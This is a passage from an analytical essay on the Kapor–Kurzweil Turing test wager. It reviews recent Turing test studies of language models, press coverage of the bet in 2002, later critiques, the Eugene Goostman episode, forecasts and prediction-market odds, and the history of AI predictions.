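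The format may explain part of that rise. Someone with a single partner may assume it is human, while a judge who knows that one of two partners is a machine will be right half the time by guessing. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also hundreds of times smaller than the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's tests, and only 31 judges in the harder test talked to it when it had a persona.

Sharon Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no time limit. Rahimov and colleagues report that judges in Temtsin's study identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 per cent of the time. This is a strong result for Kapor, but the lack of a time limit may not explain it. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the related GPT-4o, when given no persona, did no better than ELIZA even in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

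The bet's ranking condition requires more than a choice between two candidates, and a simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each judge picks the most human candidate, then the next from those left, and so on, with the same odds of preferring the machine to any one foil, and calls only her last choice a machine. An indistinguishable machine has a 56 per cent chance of passing a trial. The chance rises to about 70 per cent if judges prefer the machine to a given foil 59 per cent of the time, as with GPT-5, and to about 90 per cent if they prefer it 73 per cent of the time, as with GPT-4.5. If they prefer it only 3 per cent of the time, as Temtsin's result implies, the chance is less than 1 per cent. So the ranking condition is no great obstacle to a machine that already seems as human as the foils.

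The length of the interviews and the skill of the judges matter more. In the bet, a judge has two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as a fifteen-minute interview. GPT-5 did worse in fifteen minutes than GPT-4.5 did in five, but this may not be due to the extra time, since they are different models and LLaMa scored 56 per cent at both lengths. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these results probably understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

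Nearly a quarter of the judges who talked to ELIZA in the five-minute games took it for the human, so they were not the kind of judges Kapor was relying on. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. An ordinary person chatting with a machine may never notice anything wrong, while an AI expert trying to expose it might. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made friendly conversation, with small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games. Judges who said they knew more about language models did no better than the rest, but this doesn't show how well a real expert would do. Jones and Bergen leave tests with expert judges, interviews of an hour or more, and practice with feedback to future work.

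Judges are harder to fool when they know the person being imitated. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of the researchers, using ten years of private messages, and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues. The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few to distinguish from guessing. But the conversations had a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, partly to prevent questions about the judges' shared past with the researcher. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from someone they knew. Current methods failed to fool the acquaintances but did far better with strangers. The bet avoids this harder test because its judges should be strangers to the foils, and the machine only has to seem like a person,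 not a particular one.

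## How the essays were received, and what they show about opinion in 2002

Journalists in 2002 took more interest in the wager than in the arguments. In *Wired*'s May issue, Baer and colleagues printed it among several other bets, including one between Craig Mundie of Microsoft and Eric Schmidt of Google over pilotless airliners. Kapor and Kurzweil got a paragraph each. Kurzweil's was about reverse-engineering the brain and then educating the machine, and Kapor's was about bodily experience and outdated metaphors for the brain. *Wired* also simplified the test to one judge, one foil and one computer, and wrote, "To fool the judge is to pass the test." Its readers would have expected a much easier test than the bet's real terms required.

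Amy Harmon, in the *New York Times* that September, called the bet the biggest so far, since most people on Long Bets had staked only the minimum of $1,000. Unlike *Wired*, she quoted Kapor's passage about the SAT and *Jeopardy!* and Kurzweil's plan for a machine to read all human literature and millions of websites. The Kurzweil passage she chose has aged better than the one in *Wired*, because reading turned out to matter more than copying the brain.

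The *Oakland Tribune* got Kapor's position backwards. In *Charities sure winners from nonprofit's long shots*, William Brand (2002) wrote that Kapor had proposed that a computer would fool a human panel in 27 years. Brand probably made the mistake because he put the proposition in its positive form but still credited it to Kapor, the official predictor.

In *No Futurism*, a newspaper column from the same month, Newitz attacked the whole idea of Long Bets, arguing that people should work for social change rather than bet on it. Newitz mentioned Kapor only as one of the "bigwigs" taking part.

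Readers on KurzweilAI.net paid more attention to the arguments. They disputed whether faster chips bring better software, whether questions about the body would expose a machine, and whether a test that rewards deception is worth passing. People who comment on Kurzweil's website aren't a representative sample of opinion, so their comments show only that people were raising these objections at the time. The complaint about deception goes beyond the bettors' dispute, and professional critics of the test made similar complaints.

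### Later judgements of the arguments

*Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), an academic collection, reprinted the bet's rules, both essays and Kurzweil's rejoinder as a single chapter. The chapter is in the closing part, "Afterthoughts on Thinking Machines," next to a science-fiction writer's account of machines testing human intelligence in 2030.

The psychologist Robert Epstein, who wrote the introduction in 2007, didn't compare the two men's arguments, but he clearly shared Kurzweil's expectations. He thought programmers were unlikely to discover a set of rules behind intelligence, but "very possible" was his judgment on whether they would build machines that learn as people do. He called it "inevitable" that powerful hardware would one day scan and emulate a brain. Of these last two approaches, learning machines have so far come first.

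Epstein also wrote that most contributors expected machines far more intelligent than people, probably within 25 years. He gave no numbers, and people who write chapters about the Turing test may be more optimistic than other researchers. Some contributors held views closer to Kapor's. Bruce Edmonds argued that a program would have to be part of ordinary society for a long time before it could pass, which resembles Kapor's view that people learn mainly from experience.

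Epstein had directed the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, an early attempt to run a Turing test for prize money. Its scoring was much like the bet's. Ten judges ranked eight terminals from most to least human. A computer would pass if its median rank matched or beat that of one human, whereas the bet requires it to match or beat two of three. Five judges took the best program for a person, but it failed because it ranked below every human.

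Mark Halpern, in The New Atlantis, criticized the test itself and didn't mention the bet. He argued that people don't decide whether someone can think by questioning them, so good answers can't show that a machine thinks. He imagined a man who secretly owns the only table of sines and sells values from it. His customers take him for a brilliant mathematician, but whoever compiled the table did the thinking. Halpern thought a computer's clever answers were likewise the product of someone else's thinking.

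Kurzweil could accept all of this and still win the bet. The comparison with a table of prepared replies is also weak for a two-hour interview. Nobody could prepare a good reply for every possible conversation, so the machine has to produce new ones, and the question is then whether that process counts as thinking.

Halpern's reading of the 1991 transcripts is more relevant to the bet. One program kept printing "It came from forest fires in West Virginia," whatever the judges had typed. Two judges still found it more human than Cynthia Clay, a real person who talked wittily about Shakespeare. Three judges took Clay for a computer, some of them because she knew so much. Halpern suggested that judges should demand replies that address the ideas in their questions and penalize candidates for repeating the key words. This would have exposed the 1991 programs, which often echoed fragments of the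 question, but language models paraphrase easily, so Kapor's "smart judge" would need newer methods.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the bet in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. *Ten Years Away*, Kassan's review of the book, quotes several of her doubts, which are close to Kapor's. She thought people tend to overestimate progress in AI and underestimate how complex their own intelligence is. She also thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines could match people at translation and reading comprehension by learning only from online data, without really understanding language.

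That second doubt looks much weaker now that models trained mainly on such data can hold conversations that pass for human. But Mitchell also pointed out that simple chatbots had already fooled naive testers, so passing a short test with ordinary judges wouldn't have impressed her much.

### Watson and Eugene Goostman

IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful *Jeopardy!* champions in February 2011. Kapor had allowed for this in the passage Harmon quoted, so the win didn't refute him, but he made the task sound easier than it was. *Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns and hints, so Watson had to work out what each clue meant as well as recall the answer.

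In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy who spoke English as a second language, and it had convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. People wrote to Kurzweil to congratulate him on winning the bet.

Kurzweil replied on his website that this was premature. He objected that the persona effectively restricted the conversation and that five minutes was too short, since naive judges are easy to fool for that long. He had also chatted with Goostman. It gave the right answer to two plus two, but when he asked how many marbles he would have if he added two to a bowl of two, it replied that it had forgotten. It kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

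Kapor agreed that the bet was still open. When the Long Now Foundation asked on Twitter whether the Reading test was rigorous enough to settle it, he answered "Not at all," according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). His answer is unsurprising, since he would have lost the bet if the test had counted as a pass. Kurzweil's answer is stronger evidence that the bet was still open, even though the rules did not let him claim a win from someone else's test.

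Two of Goostman's developers, Eugene Demchenko and Vladimir Veselov, had written a chapter in the 2009 collection about passing the test by exploiting the judges' limitations and personal styles. Goostman's persona did this by letting judges attribute its odd answers to youth or poor English, and such simple tricks could evidently bring a program some success in a short test.

### What Kurzweil expects now

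In his 2005 book, Kurzweil had predicted announcements like Reading's. He expected knowledgeable observers to debunk the early ones, and thought a machine would reach the real threshold long before most people agreed it had passed.

Kurzweil gave a more definite timetable in an interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). He had expected about five years in which some people would say machines were passing and others wouldn't believe it. He thought this period had begun and that everyone would agree by 2029. Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) and Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) both treated recent results for language models as a pass. But general agreement wouldn't win Kurzweil the bet without an official session.

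In the same interview, Kurzweil said there were still things a machine couldn't quite do, and that it would need a consistent personality. He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) mattered more than the Turing test. By AGI he means a system that can do what an expert in every field can do. That is a much higher standard than seeming human in a chat, yet he predicts both for the same date.

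In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, challenged Elon Musk to a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other backers raised the stake to $500,000 and that Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk didn't respond. Marcus proposed practical tasks instead of a Turing test, such as turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer could check.

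### The odds

Forecasters lean towards Kurzweil, though by very different margins. Reeves's *Manifold Creator* lists a question like Barnett's on Manifold, a site where people trade predictions for play money. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner.

| Question | Date of odds | Participants | Chance of a pass or a Kurzweil win |
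|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, official result | July 2025 | 63 | 60% |
| Metaculus (Barnett) | 30 October 2025 | 525 | 85% |
| Manifold (Reeves) | 10 June 2026 | 985 | 54% |

The dates and the participants differ, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Some of the doubt may also concern whether the committee will hold a proper test in time, rather than what machines can do.

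Metaculus also asked when an AI would first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test. Its 175 forecasters gave a median answer of May 2029, so they thought a pass by the end of that year only somewhat more likely than not. The 85 per cent forecast for the bet is a good deal higher. The two groups of forecasters may have differed, but the gap also makes sense if forecasters noticed that the bet doesn't require expert judges.

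### Kapor's history of AI

Kapor's warning about expert systems is part of a short history of AI that starts with the high hopes for early programs. He could have included more examples. *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), a hobby site, lists a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

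A list of failures can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because it leaves out their successes. Simon and Newell's chess forecast also came true, though late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. That is a reason to distrust forecasters' dates more than their goals. But Kurzweil's bet has a deadline, and if his forecast were as late as theirs, he would miss it by decades and lose.

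The most awkward precedent for Kurzweil is a prediction by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher. In 1988 Moravec was confident that exponential growth would produce computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. His argument was very close to Kurzweil's, and his date was already starting to look doubtful in 2002.

Kurzweil had rejected expert systems too, and in the *Wired* extract he ruled out relying on a single genetic algorithm, a program that improves by trial and selection, to evolve human intelligence by itself. He could therefore attribute the old failures to methods he had rejected. That is a reasonable answer to the expert-system bust, but it doesn't address Moravec, who was also relying on faster hardware.

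### How unusual were their views?

Kurzweil often says that experts thought him far too optimistic, and he cites a meeting at Stanford around 2000. His accounts of it, given many years later, differ widely. In 2014 he wrote that the experts' consensus had been hundreds of years, if ever. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that about 80 per cent of several hundred experts had agreed that AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. In both accounts, most of the experts there thought 2029 was much too early.

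There are better figures for 2006, when a conference at Dartmouth College marked fifty years of AI. Kurzweil remembered the consensus there as 25 to 50 years, but the published tally doesn't support this. Of 123 respondents asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, only 23 chose a date within 50 years. Fifty chose more than 50 years, and 50 chose never. The respondents all attended one conference, four years after the bet, and simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than passing a text conversation. Still, Kurzweil's timetable would have put him in a small minority among them.

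Kurzweil looks more typical when compared with other people who published dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. In 2002 Kurzweil was allowing about 27 years, slightly longer than that range. But people who publish a date probably expect AI sooner than people who don't, so these predictions can't show what most researchers believed.

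Specialists disagreed about how well AI was progressing. Halpern quotes Maurice Wilkes, a computing pioneer, who wrote in 1992 that there had been no tangible progress towards Turing's goal in forty years. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complained in 2003 that the field had been "brain-dead since the 1970s" because expert systems never built up common sense. In 1996, Raj Reddy, another leading researcher, saw steady progress and pointed to chess and to computers that could steer a car. Halpern chose his quotations to support a critical essay, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

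Some critics rejected Kurzweil's programme more completely than Kapor did. The philosopher John Searle was among those who challenged Kurzweil in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002). In Searle's best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by matching symbols in a book, and so could seem fluent without understanding a word. Searle could therefore accept that a machine had passed the test and still deny that it understood anything. A pass would, however, disprove Kapor's prediction that a machine's lack of human experience would show in the conversation.

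Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer, held views closer to Kapor's. In *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000) he argued that software doesn't improve as fast as hardware, a direct objection to Kurzweil's timetable. He also told the *New York Times* that if a computer passed the Turing test, the person might have become "dumber and more computerlike." Kapor likewise worried that optimists make computers look better by underrating people.

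Kapor and Kurzweil were both entrepreneurs, so their essays can't show what AI researchers thought. Although they bet against each other, both thought a machine would need human-level intelligence to pass a proper test, and neither expected anyone to build such a machine by writing down rules.

Others at the time questioned both assumptions. Douglas Lenat, who ran the AI company Cycorp, called the Turing test "a red herring" in 2001. He was still trying to give a computer common sense by supplying it with a vast number of facts and the means to reason from them. Epstein thought that a machine that passed might not think as people do.

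The essays also leave out the idea that came to matter most, estimating how likely each possible next word is. Jason Hutchens included a section on this, under the name "stochastic language modelling," when he wrote about conversation programs for the 2009 collection, which took a decade to put together. Large language models do the same thing with far more text and computing power.
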